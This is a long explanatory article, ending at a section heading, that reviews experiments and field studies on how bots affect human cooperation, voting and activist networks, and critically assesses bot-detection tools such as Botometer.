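A cooperator earns more if she drops defectors. Suppose she has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate. She pays 25 cents and receives 30, gaining 5 cents. If she cuts her links to the two defectors, she pays only 15 cents and still receives 30, gaining 15 cents. Each defector loses the 10 cents they used to receive from her. As cooperators gathered together, they gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen in the other conditions. Some people who had been defecting also began to cooperate.

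The bots offered everyone, including defectors, new links to cooperators. A defector who accepted gained another person to exploit, and the cooperator couldn't refuse the link. The new neighbour also made it more expensive for the cooperator to keep cooperating.

The group whose bots offered to drop defectors happened to start with the lowest cooperation rate, which left more room for an increase. But it also finished far above the groups without bots, and statistical tests that follow individual choices over the rounds confirm the difference. Some of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners, since the random offers provided just as many and were enough to stop the usual decline in cooperation. The further rise came from targeting defectors.

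In two other conditions, the bots offered no changes to links and only set an example. Some always cooperated, and others played "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the neighbour's last choice. Cooperation fell much as it did without bots. However, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of research on mixed groups, reports that covert bots that always cooperate raise cooperation in some experiments, especially when they are spread widely across a network. Bots that never change their choice have more influence in some voting games.

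A single bot was also enough to raise cooperation if it adapted to its neighbours. Shirado and Christakis gave it five links and a short set of rules:

1. If a neighbour has just defected, leave them and link to a cooperator.
2. If a neighbour has cooperated but is linked to a defector, suggest cutting that link.
3. If a neighbour has cooperated and so have all their neighbours, introduce them to another cooperator.

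In later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions, which it offered only to cooperators in cooperative surroundings. The same kind of offer had failed when bots made it to everyone from the start.

### The program matters more than the disguise

The contrast between 31.7 and 79.4 percent is unusually clear evidence that a bot's effect depends on its program, because the bots in the two conditions differed only in which links they offered to change. They were equally numerous, passed for people, cooperated in every round and gave away the same amount of money. In a separate test, bots that offered to drop defectors also worked when players knew which of their neighbours were bots, though knowing that a partner is a machine matters more in other games.

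In the rating game, too, people scored almost twice as much with truthful bots as with deceptive ones, although both kinds had the same disguise and searched in the same way. The bots' programming also mattered in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, an earlier study by Shirado and Christakis in which players had to choose a different colour from each of their neighbours. Some bots picked a colour at random 10 or 30 percent of the time, and groups coordinated better with somewhat erratic bots.

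The helpful bots in the partner experiment told people nothing false about each other and relied on the software's accurate record of who had just cooperated. A bot that followed the same rules with forged records could cut off cooperators instead. The previous experiments with faked reputations suggest this is a serious weakness. Shirado and Christakis list the accuracy of the bots' information among the things they did not test.

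Bots can also influence people who never come across them. *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (2022) offers a proof of concept in which bots change how a platform's recommendation system represents its content and users, which sways the opinions of people who respond to the recommendations. These changes are also traces in a shared environment, but they are much harder to notice than a dark square on a table.

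More cooperation does not always leave a group better off. In the partner experiment, the bots that encouraged people to drop defectors initially reduced the number of links in the networks, which gave people fewer chances to benefit from each other. The number of links later recovered. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) found a more lasting loss in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. A few bots were enough to promote cooperation, especially if they influenced players negatively. As the number of bots grew, cooperation persisted but the players' total earnings fell.

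## A few stubborn bots in a voting game

In the partner experiment, bots that always cooperated had little influence when they only set an example. Bots that always vote the same way may matter more, because a group that needs broad agreement must either get their votes or find enough votes without them. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) put such bots into a game about collective decisions, which they ran with 2,520 people recruited online.

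### The voter game

Each game has 24 players, 12 in a yellow party and 12 in a purple one, and lasts 240 seconds. Players declare which party they intend to vote for and can change their minds until time runs out. A party wins if it finishes with more than 60 percent of the votes. Each of its members then gets $2, and each member of the other party gets 50 cents. If neither party passes 60 percent, the game ends in deadlock and nobody gets anything.

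A party needs 60 percent of the 24 votes to win, which means at least 15. It has only 12 members, so at least three opponents must vote for it. Voting for the other side is a form of cooperation, because a player gives up the chance of $2 so that everyone gets something.

Each player sees only a running poll of a few players, six in the baseline games, and knows that it is a sample. Stewart and colleagues call the pattern of who appears in whose poll the influence network. In every network they built for the experiment, each player appeared in the same number of polls, so all had equal influence.

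Players were much less likely to back their own party when their poll showed the other party winning. They backed their own party about 98 percent of the time when the poll showed it winning, and 91 to 96 percent of the time when the poll pointed to deadlock. When the poll showed the other party winning, they backed their own only 60 percent of the time early in the game and 57 percent later. These averages from the experiment are given in *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022).

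A player who prefers deadlock to defeat has no reason to switch, whatever the poll shows. Stewart and colleagues use the term "zealots" for players who always back their own party. A zealot bot does this automatically.

### How a party can waste its influence

A party gains most if it reaches as many opponents as possible with just enough of its own voters to make them think they have lost. To measure how well a party does this, the researchers give each voter a score called influence assortment. If Δ is the share of a voter's poll that belongs to her own party, her score *a* is:

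*a* = Δ, if Δ is at least 1/2

*a* = −(1 − Δ), if Δ is less than 1/2

If a voter's poll of six includes four members of her own party, she scores 4/6, or +0.67. If it includes only two, she scores −(1 − 2/6), or −0.67. The score jumps at the halfway point because the researchers assume that people are strongly drawn to whichever side leads in their poll. The printed formula gives an evenly split poll +0.5, but the paper reports an assortment of 0 for the baseline games, where every poll was evenly split. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between the parties, because both would get the same score.

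A party's influence gap, *G*, is the difference between the two parties' average scores, counting only human voters:

*G* = (average *a* of its own members) − (average *a* of its opponents)

An example shows how a gap can arise between equal parties. If all 24 players appear in six polls each, Yellow has 72 appearances to distribute and so does Purple. Suppose each Yellow voter's poll contains four Yellow players and two Purple ones. That takes up 48 of Yellow's appearances and leaves 24 for the polls of Purple voters, which could be divided in several ways:

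- All 12 Purple voters see two Yellow players each. Every Purple voter thinks Purple is winning, and almost nobody switches.
- Four Purple voters see six Yellow players each. They think they have lost, and about 43 percent of them switch late in the game, which gives Yellow 1.7 extra votes on average.
- Six Purple voters see four Yellow players each. They also think they have lost, and Yellow gains about 2.6 votes, close to the three it needs.

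In the last arrangement, every Yellow voter scores +0.67. Six Purple voters score −0.67, and the other six, who see only Purple players, score +1, so Purple's average is 0.17. Yellow's influence gap is therefore 0.5, the same as in the skewed networks that Stewart and colleagues tested. Purple has as many appearances as Yellow, but half of them go to six voters who already supported Purple.

Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that one party wins more seats than its votes would normally earn. Six voters get a misleading picture of the whole group, even though every number in the polls is correct.

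### Five versions of the game

The researchers used the baseline games to estimate how people respond to polls, then used those estimates to predict the outcomes of four other versions. The published totals are consistent with 20 games of each version, except the one with bots in one party, which would have had 40.

| Version | Average vote share of the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
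|---|---|---|
| Evenly split polls (baseline) | Neither favoured | 55% |
| Network skewed towards one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six zealot bots in one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties see mostly their own side | Neither favoured | 15% |
| Zealot bots in both parties | Neither favoured | 0% |

Skewing the network helped the favoured party, which got up to 67 percent of the vote and won significantly more often than its opponents. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reported that a party could win "up to 60 percent of the time", but that confuses votes with victories, and fewer than half of these games had a winner.

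The bots had a weaker effect. The researchers placed them where they would sway the most opponents, and the bots' party got up to 63 percent of the vote. It averaged 53 percent, which was significantly more than half but slightly below the range the researchers had predicted. The party did not win significantly more often than its opponents.

An average of 53 percent is about 12.7 votes out of 24, less than one vote above the party's 12 members. Some of that advantage probably came from the bots' own votes, since six people in their place would sometimes have switched sides. The bots therefore probably changed even fewer human votes than the average suggests.

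The bots' clearest effect was to prevent agreement. The share of games with a winner fell from 55 to 18 percent, probably because six of the 12 voters in the bots' party were bots that never changed their votes. The opposing party needed three extra votes and could get them only from the six people in the bots' party. The bots' party had 12 human opponents to persuade, but it rarely persuaded enough of them.

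Zealots have far more power in simpler theories. In the standard "voter model", people have no party or payoff and just keep copying a randomly chosen neighbour. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) gives the average opinion that results, on a scale from −1 to +1, as

*m* = (*Z*₊ − *Z*₋) / (*Z*₊ + *Z*₋)

where *Z*₊ and *Z*₋ are the numbers of zealots on each side. Six zealots against three would give +1/3, or a two-thirds majority, however large the population was. Six against none would eventually convert everyone. In the voter game, six against none moved the vote by three percentage points, because people had their own reasons to stay loyal.

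In this formula, equal numbers of zealots on each side cancel out and leave the average at zero. The average vote was also even in the 20 games with bots on both sides, but all of those games ended in deadlock. That is too few games to show that agreement was impossible. If each game had a 10 percent chance of a winner, 20 deadlocks in a row would still happen about one time in eight. But the researchers had predicted a winner in only 1 percent of these games, and the published totals suggest that three bots in each party were enough to cause deadlock.

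### When both sides manipulate

Stewart and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. A party gains if it alone skews the network, so its rival has a reason to do the same. When both do, they rarely reach the agreement that would benefit everyone.

This can be checked by converting the results into average earnings per player. The calculations below assume that the favoured party won eight of the nine skewed games that had a winner, which is consistent with the published significance test.

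| Who has skewed the network | Earnings in the first party | Earnings in the second party |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 69 cents | 69 cents |
| The first party | 83 cents | 30 cents |
| Both | 19 cents | 19 cents |

Manipulation is a social dilemma in that the first party earns more by manipulating alone, but both parties earn much less when both manipulate. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the second party would also earn more by retaliating, but here its earnings fall from 30 cents to 19 when it does. With 20 games of each kind, that difference is too small to rely on, but there is no sign that retaliation raises earnings.

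Retaliation makes more sense if a party mainly wants to stop its rival from winning. Retaliating cuts the rival's victories from about eight in 20 games to one or two. In the rating game, people competing for rank also gained by making others do worse. Political parties often have similar motives, since they compete for the same seats.

The case for using bots is weaker still, because they made their party less likely to win even though they raised its share of the vote. Even if the party with bots won every game that had a winner, its human members would earn only about 36 cents on average, roughly half of what they earned without bots. Bots might be more useful where a simple majority wins, since 53 percent of the vote would then be enough. But without the threat of deadlock, voters would have less reason to abandon their own party, so the party with bots might not reach 53 percent.

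The researchers built the networks and placed the bots, so nobody in the experiment chose to manipulate anyone. The results show why an arms race could end in deadlock, but not that parties would start one. The groups also had no chance to agree to stop, which is how people often escape such dilemmas when they deal with each other repeatedly.

The idea of an arms race has some theoretical support. *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (2024) models rivals who try to radicalise a community through the news and end up polarising it, and describes "a kind of arms race in misinformation".

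But manipulators can also offset each other. *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2025) models people whose stated opinions blend their private views with what their neighbours say. Some pretend to hold different private views to pull their neighbours closer to their real position. In simulations on networks from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, these pretenders could significantly increase polarisation and disagreement. But adding more of them sometimes reduced disagreement, because they pulled in opposite directions. The model has no 60 percent threshold, so opposing lies can balance out without leaving the group unable to decide.

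### Would real voters rather lose than have deadlock?

The voter game's results depend on paying people to compromise. Flynn and Harbridge (2016), in *How Partisan Conflict in Congress Affects Public Opinion*, tested whether Americans have a preference for compromise. They told 693 people about a debate on energy policy and varied how it ended. Both parties want cheaper energy and less dependence on imports but disagree about how to achieve this. People approved more of how Congress handled the issue when the other party won than when nothing passed.

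Harbridge-Yong later gave people's full order of preference on issues where they agree on the goal: a win for their own side, a compromise, a win for the other side, and finally gridlock. The voter game uses the same order but has no compromise option. On gun ownership, where the parties disagree about the goal, Flynn and Harbridge expected people to see gridlock as no worse than defeat. Voters who feel that way would have no reason to switch in the game.

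Approving of Congress after the other side has won is also much easier than voting for the other side. Engle and Morsky (2024), in *The dynamics of strategic voting*, collect evidence on how often people abandon their first choice. In Florida's 2010 Senate race, many voters readily switched from the Democrat to an independent who had a better chance of beating the Republican. In a 2017 election in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, most people overestimated their own party's chances, so few voted strategically. Polls can't persuade voters to give way if those voters don't believe they are losing.

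Stewart and colleagues partly addressed this problem with simulations in which a fifth of the players preferred deadlock to defeat. The influence gap still predicted who would do better. But the share of such voters probably varies a lot between issues and may rise when people come to dislike the other party more.

Deadlock may not be so bad, either. The game makes it the worst outcome for the group by giving it no payoff, but Engle and Morsky point out that deadlock can also protect a minority from an unchecked majority. Bots that block agreement on a harmful proposal may help the group.

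### Larger groups

A group of 24 is much smaller than an electorate, so Stewart and colleagues also simulated 100,000 larger networks in which some people had far more connections than others. They assigned people to parties at random, but large influence gaps still arose, and some shifted the vote by as much as 40 percentage points between parties of equal size. In other simulations, a party with half as many supporters as its rival won a majority. To get these figures, the researchers assumed that people in large networks respond to polls as players did in the four-minute game.

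In a large network, who has the most connections may determine whether local impressions mislead people. In *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which most of a person's neighbours hold one view while most of the network holds the other. As the network grows, the probability of such an illusion approaches zero if opinions are spread uniformly at random, but it can approach one if opinions depend on how many connections people have. For example, if most people oppose a plan but the few hundred accounts that everyone follows support it, most people would see mainly support. A small number of fake accounts could create a similar impression if they attracted enough followers, but the same number scattered at random would probably go unnoticed.

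The main challenge to the influence gap comes from Bara and colleagues, who simulated more than 33,000 elections using the behaviour that Stewart and colleagues had measured. They put 20 voters into networks of tight communities, because real people tend to cluster this way. When the two parties were equal in size, the gap hardly predicted the result, with a correlation below 0.3. When the parties differed in size, the gap alone explained 84 percent of the variation in results, but the number of initial supporters in each party alone explained 88 percent, and the two together explained 90 percent.

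Voters who mostly see people who agree with them rarely switch parties, because their polls show their own party ahead. The final vote therefore looks much like the initial one.

This is a good reason to doubt that the influence gap is a general tool for forecasting elections. It does not undermine the experiment itself, in which the skewed networks shifted real people's votes. Counting supporters also doesn't help when the parties are equal in size, as they were in every game that Stewart and colleagues ran with people. The weak correlation in the equal-party simulations is the more serious criticism, because it suggests that the pattern of connections may matter less in clustered networks than in the ones the researchers designed.

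Engle and Morsky's simulations also qualify the finding that people who mostly see their own side end up in deadlock. Their 350 voters could copy each other's strategies, and one strategy was to seek gridlock by always voting against the majority of one's neighbours. This strategy did well when neighbourhoods were evenly mixed. Moderate echo chambers made it less rewarding, so fewer voters adopted it and agreement became more likely. Very strong echo chambers produced gridlock again, because most voters became zealots.

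Whether the group agreed also depended on the balance between the parties. When about 80 percent of voters belonged to one party, many in the minority gave way and the group usually reached a large majority. Evenly divided electorates tended towards gridlock. If this is right, stubborn bots are most likely to block agreement in groups that already struggle to agree.

### Networks outside the laboratory

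Stewart and colleagues also looked for influence gaps in real political networks. For legislatures, they used records of which members co-sponsored bills together. Democrats in the US Congress consistently had positive assortment, while Republicans had less until the mid-1990s, when they nearly caught up. In six of eight European legislative chambers, the governing and opposition parties differed significantly.

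Three more networks came from online politics before US elections. *Here's what happens when political bubbles collide*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, gives their sizes: 1,490 blogs that linked to each other in 2004, more than 250,000 tweets by 18,470 people in 2010, and 27,852 news items shared by 938 Twitter users in 2016. The influence gap favoured Republicans in the first two and Democrats in the third. Many of the gaps in these networks and the legislatures were as large as those that shifted the vote by more than 10 percentage points in the game.

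However, the researchers measured the gaps in these data but did not test whether they changed any votes. Two politicians who sponsor the same bill may have influenced each other, or they may have agreed from the start. A link from one blog to another doesn't show that readers followed it, let alone that they took it as a sign of how an election would go. But in the game, the researchers created the bias deliberately and could compare the results with the baseline.

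The bots' role is even harder to apply to real politics, because in the game they had votes. Six bots held a quarter of all the votes, so the opposing party could get the three extra votes it needed from only six people. Bots on a social network cannot vote in an election, so they can block agreement only by changing what people do. They have more direct power in online polls and petitions, where a fake account may count as much as a real one.

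The game may understate what bots can do, because its bots appeared only as numbers in a poll. They couldn't argue with anyone, unlike AI accounts that create a false consensus in conversation. But the game may also overstate bots' influence, because its players had little other information. They had four minutes, a party that the researchers had assigned to them, and a poll of a few strangers. Most voters in a real election know far more about the parties, and many make up their minds long before they see any bots.

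## Bots among Black Lives Matter activists in 2020

Researchers know which players are bots in a laboratory game, but on a real social network they have to work out which accounts are bots, and then whether the people around them would have behaved differently without the bots. Both problems affect a study of Black Lives Matter (BLM), the American movement against racism and police violence. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests spread across the country, with more than 700 on Saturday 6 June.

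Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, report that people with more bots around them at the height of the protests later had weaker ties to one another, and that this loss was concentrated among the movement's supporters. But the association is very small in one of their two analyses, and both depend on a bot count that is hard to trust.

### Following a network from June to September

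The researchers collected about 2.5 million tweets from 7 and 8 June that contained terms such as "BLM" or "George Floyd". They linked two accounts if one had retweeted or quoted the other, and kept a core of 92,078 accounts, each linked to at least two others in it. They classed 50,982 of these accounts (55 percent) as bots and 27,221 as human, and left the rest unclassified.

They then looked at whom the same accounts retweeted on 1 and 2 September and measured in two ways how well connected the humans still were.

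The first measure concerns one person's contacts. Suppose Ana has four human contacts, who form six possible pairs. If three of those pairs are linked, the clustering of her network is 3/6, or 0.5. For a person with *k* contacts and *e* links among them, the formula is:

*C* = 2*e* / (*k*(*k* − 1))

Clustering can fall even if Ana keeps all her contacts, because those contacts may lose touch with each other. To measure how many bots surrounded her, the researchers counted the links between her contacts and bots. They left out her links to bots because those would partly reflect her own choices. This analysis covered 3,291 people who were active before, during and after the peak.

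The second measure concerns communities. The researchers used software to find sets of four accounts in the June network that were all linked to each other, and merged sets that shared three members. They kept the resulting communities that had at least three humans. The paper reports 677 of these in one place and 642 in the main models. A community's density is the number of links between its human members divided by the number possible. Six people could have 15 links, so if they have nine, the density is 0.6. The researchers measured a community's exposure to bots in the same way, using links between its humans and its bots.

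The statistical models also controlled for how cohesive each network had been on 1 and 2 May, before Floyd's death, since more cohesive groups may differ in other ways. Other controls included the age of people's accounts, how much they posted, how many posts they liked, and how many accounts they followed relative to their number of followers.

### A small association

More bots in June were associated with a greater loss of cohesion by September on both measures. The table shows how the estimate changed as the researchers added controls. The two columns use different scales, so estimates can be compared only within a column.

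| What the model includes | Clustering of personal networks | Density of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Bot exposure only | −0.28 | −0.87 |
| Also earlier cohesion | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.89 |
| Also the other controls | −0.04 | −0.71 |

In personal networks, the association shrank by about nine tenths once the model included earlier clustering. Bots were more common around people whose networks were already tightly knit, and those networks loosened most whether or not bots were present. The published estimates imply that bot exposure explains about 0.15 percent of the variation that the other controls leave unexplained. The association remained after a correction for the overlap between people's networks, but an effect this small could easily come from something the researchers did not measure.

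The result is stronger for communities, where bot exposure explains about 2 percent of the remaining variation and the controls reduce the estimate only moderately.

The evidence that supporters lost most is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model, to score people's support for the movement from −1 to 1 based on their earlier tweets. They then split the sample at the median score of 0.6, so the group they call "detractors" includes neutral people and some mild supporters. The model's scores agreed well with those of two human coders in a test that used tweets about the climate movement Extinction Rebellion rather than Black Lives Matter.

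In personal networks, the estimate was about −0.06 for supporters and +0.15 for everyone else. Li and colleagues describe the relationship in the second group as "flatter", but by their estimates, non-supporters had more clustered networks in September if more bots had surrounded them. If bots dissolve human ties, it is odd that they would strengthen ties for half the sample. In communities, the difference between supporters and others was not statistically significant at any of the three cut-offs the researchers used to define a bot.

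### Would the ties have faded anyway?

Bots were not distributed at random, so the people around them may have differed from the start. For example, one group of activists might be local organisers who have worked together for years, and another might be strangers who all retweeted the same viral video in June. Bots that target popular posts would gather around the strangers, who would probably stop retweeting each other by September whatever the bots did. The controls for May help, but two days of retweets are weak evidence of how long a friendship is likely to last.

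Another problem is that the software selected communities because they were dense in June, so their density was likely to fall on average. The densest communities had the furthest to fall, and they may also have had the most links to bots simply because their members retweeted a lot. As the paper describes them, the controls include density in May but not at the peak, so they don't rule out this possibility.

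The June network includes only posts about BLM, while the September network includes posts on any subject, because the researchers wanted to know whether people stayed in touch after the topic faded. Links between humans were denser across the whole network in September than in June, which may just be because more posts were eligible. Some of the "erosion" in personal networks is therefore a smaller increase in density rather than a decrease. When the researchers counted only BLM posts in September, the association with bots remained in both analyses, but the difference between supporters and others was no longer significant. They could follow only 714 of the 3,291 personal networks this way.

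Even a real loss of retweet ties might not matter much for cooperation. A retweet takes one tap, and two people who retweet each other may never have exchanged a word. Activists who met in June could have moved to a group chat or a weekly meeting, and this would count as a lost tie in the study. The researchers did not measure whether anyone attended fewer protests, gave less money or stopped organising. Their explanation, that bots add noise and make it less rewarding for people to communicate, is plausible but untested. They also write that the loss of ties has little to do with what bots say, but they did not compare bots that posted different things.

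The same team's earlier work casts some doubt on whether bots drive activists away. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied Twitter discussion of Extinction Rebellion's protests in late 2019. They compared 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot with 184 similar people who had not, over the 30 days before and after. The first group's tweets became more negative. They tweeted more if the bot was a type that imitates grassroots campaigners, and less if it was another type. But their support for the protests did not change significantly, with 9 percent of them moving towards neutrality, compared with 10 percent of the others. This comparison is better suited to finding causes because it follows the same people before and after a specific event. However, people who choose to answer a bot may already be inclined to argue.

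### How software identifies bots

Researchers outside a platform cannot see who runs an account, so they have to judge it by its behaviour. The best-known tool for this is Botometer, launched in 2014 as BotOrNot. According to *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), the tool uses more than a thousand features to assess how closely a Twitter account resembles known bots. These include when the account posts, what words it uses and whom it follows.

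The early versions worked in three steps:

1. The makers collected accounts that someone had already labelled as bots or humans.
2. The software used these examples to build many decision trees, each of which sorts accounts through a series of questions about their features.
3. For a new account, every tree gave a verdict, and the score was the share of trees that chose "bot".

A score of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the tool's decision trees classified the account as a bot. *Social Bots*, a guide by the tool's developers (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), explains that users often misread this as a 70 percent chance that the account was a bot. That probability also depends on how common bots are among the accounts being checked.

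Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector correctly identifies 90 percent of the bots and 90 percent of the humans.

| | Bots | Humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as bots | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged accounts, about 32 percent, are bots. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would put the share of bots at 14 percent, almost three times the true figure. If half of the accounts were bots, 90 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

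It is possible to correct for these errors if one knows how often they happen. If *F* is the share of accounts flagged, *s* the share of bots that the detector catches and *f* the share of humans it wrongly flags, the true share of bots is:

*p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), which is the correct 5 percent. But *s* and *f* vary between groups of accounts. Yang and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection of accounts often did badly on a different one. Some did worse than chance, which suggests that the collections contained conflicting examples of what a bot looks like.

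Later versions of Botometer tried to address these problems. One added the probability that an account is a bot, assuming that 15 percent of all accounts are bots, and the next trained a separate classifier for each type of bot. The 15 percent comes from a 2017 study that itself used an earlier version of Botometer and estimated that between 9 and 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots.

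### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy cases, either elected politicians or bots that openly describe themselves as bots, and the rest came from a collection that the tool's makers had used to train it. The tool ranked the accounts fairly well, with an 85 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. But when the researchers adjusted the sample so that 15 percent were bots and used a strict cut-off of 0.76, the tool missed about 80 percent of the bots, and 41 percent of the accounts it flagged were human. That share was 76 percent when the humans were German politicians.

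Scores also changed over time. In three months of daily checks, 27 percent of the main set of self-declared bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers ran the tool.

Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had wrongly flagged and found one such case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. They accept that a newer version performs better, and still consider the tool useful if researchers check its results by hand.

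Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, criticize the tool much more harshly. In 2018, they found that it flagged as bots 47 percent of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter. A year later it flagged 0.4 percent, possibly because its makers had added these politicians to the training data as examples of humans.

They also repeated a study that had reported that 9.9 percent of German parties' followers were bots in 2017. Using the same cut-off in 2019, they got 51.8 percent. They checked 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and others had shared a post from Instagram or a score from a game.

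These mistakes would be less common among BLM's core accounts, which were all active. But Gallwitz and Kreil found similar errors in a study of people who had tweeted about vaccines. Of 121 flagged accounts, 116 belonged to people or organisations, including several doctors, and showed no signs of automation. The other five were harmless. They also cite a study of tweets about masks in which researchers checked 500 accounts and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29. Many of the 29 were people who tweeted a lot.

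Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that research based on Botometer has studied only the tool's mistakes. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with a true share of almost 3 percent, or about 7,000 bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts. Someone checking by hand would also miss a convincing enough bot.

Botometer's defenders can point to an outside test, cited in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), in which the tool was over 90 percent accurate on most collections of bots. But this mainly shows how many known bots it catches. Critics are more concerned about how many people it mistakes for bots, which matters more when bots are rare.

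Yang and colleagues agree with Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that researchers shouldn't treat every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. They say the most accurate approach is to label a sample of the accounts under study and train a new detector on it. Where that isn't feasible, they suggest comparing the spread of scores between groups. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject this because the spread can differ even between two groups made up entirely of humans.

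### If many of the bots were people

Li and colleagues identified bots more carefully than most. They classed an account as a bot only if it scored at least 0.65 on Botometer and at least one of their own detectors also flagged it, and they repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.75. Requiring a second detector to flag the account removes many errors if the detectors make different mistakes, but fewer if they tend to misclassify the same people, which is likely when they are trained on similar public collections of accounts. The study doesn't report checking the flagged BLM accounts by hand.

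The true share of bots may be 55 percent, but a detector that wrongly flags many humans could produce the same figure when the share is much lower. If the combined detector caught 90 percent of bots and wrongly flagged 10 percent of humans, the true share would be about 56 percent. If it wrongly flagged 40 percent of humans, the true share would be 30 percent, and about half of the accounts flagged as bots would belong to people. A 40 percent error rate is pessimistic when two detectors must both flag an account, though Botometer alone has wrongly flagged a larger share of members of Congress.

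The doubt is greater because the researchers collected the tweets some time after the protests, when Twitter had already had a chance to suspend accounts. Li and colleagues point out that this could make them underestimate bot activity. But it also means the most obvious bots may have been missing from the data, so a larger share of the accounts flagged as bots may have been people.

Detectors are more likely to misjudge people who behave unusually, as many activists do during a protest. Random errors would probably make a real effect look smaller, because they would blur the difference between people with many bots around them and people with few, but these errors could make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose that Maya, a real activist, retweets hundreds of posts on 7 June and a detector flags her as a bot. Her friends' links to her now count as exposure to a bot, and her own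 ties disappear from the human network. If her friends lose interest in the protests by September and stop retweeting each other, the group will appear to have broken up after exposure to a bot, when the study would have found only that groups around very active people were short-lived.

Stricter cut-offs can't fully solve this problem, because Gallwitz and Kreil found people with scores as high as 4.9 out of 5. The estimate for communities also shrank from −0.71 to about −0.41 with stricter cut-offs. One might have expected a larger estimate if the accounts that remained were mostly real bots, although the set of communities also changed slightly. The best test would be to check a few hundred of the flagged accounts by hand and see whether the association holds for those that really are automated.

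That is harder than it used to be, because Twitter (now X) ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. Language models have since made bots much better at imitating people, though this doesn't affect data from 2020. Even a perfect bot detector would miss the many deceptive accounts that people run by hand, including some in the networks that Facebook's investigators have identified around elections.

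### Bots and low-credibility content

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, a 2018 study by Shao and colleagues, did much to raise concern about bots on Twitter. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the study, bots helped to spread articles from unreliable sources by sharing them early and by mentioning popular users who might then share them. This would be efficient because a few accounts can make an article look popular before many people have seen it.

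Shao and colleagues identified bots with Botometer, so the later criticism of the tool applies to their results too. Some of the early sharers they classified as bots may have been enthusiastic people. Even if they were bots, their early sharing doesn't show that the articles would have spread less without them.

According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, another 2018 study, published in *Science*, found that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter because of humans rather than bots. The two findings are compatible, since bots could start spreading an article and people could then spread it further, but the *Science* finding suggests that removing bots would not solve the problem. That study also used Botometer, so how much bots contributed remains uncertain.

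Later research found that other accounts can also influence bots. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers released simple bots with no political leaning. After several months of interacting with other accounts, the bots began to share low-credibility content. Some bots that spread such content may therefore be repeating what the people around them post.

### Did drone strikes silence Russia's bots?

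A bot count can also mislead by measuring the wrong kind of bot. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then said that there was less hate on social media "because there were fewer bots". Automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to about 0.4 percent of its recent peak around the time of the strikes, as Allnutt (2026) reports in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*. But most of this traffic came from programs that scan websites for Yandex's search engine, not from fake accounts.

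Other people shared graphs showing a sudden drop in X posts containing certain political phrases. Researchers pointed out that some of these graphs included a day that had not ended, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026).

Groups that track Russian propaganda found little or no change. The bot networks monitored by LetsData kept to their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). A month later, CAT-UA reported that on 8 and 11 October, two of the days when strikes hit, pro-Kremlin messages became less common on three of the five topics it followed. *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych 2026) calls these "indirect signs of a partial dip". Some topics would probably have declined on those days anyway. Many of the networks that spread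 disinformation for the Kremlin also operate from outside Russia (Deilmann 2026, *Gekaufte Mehrheit*).

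## Deceptive accounts in the US elections of 2016 and 2020

The fake accounts that most alarmed Americans after the 2016 presidential election belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. People ran the accounts by hand, so bot detectors would have been little use against them. Twitter later identified many of the accounts and released their posts, which let researchers study who had seen them and whether it made any difference, without having to guess which accounts were fake.

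### What the Internet Research Agency did

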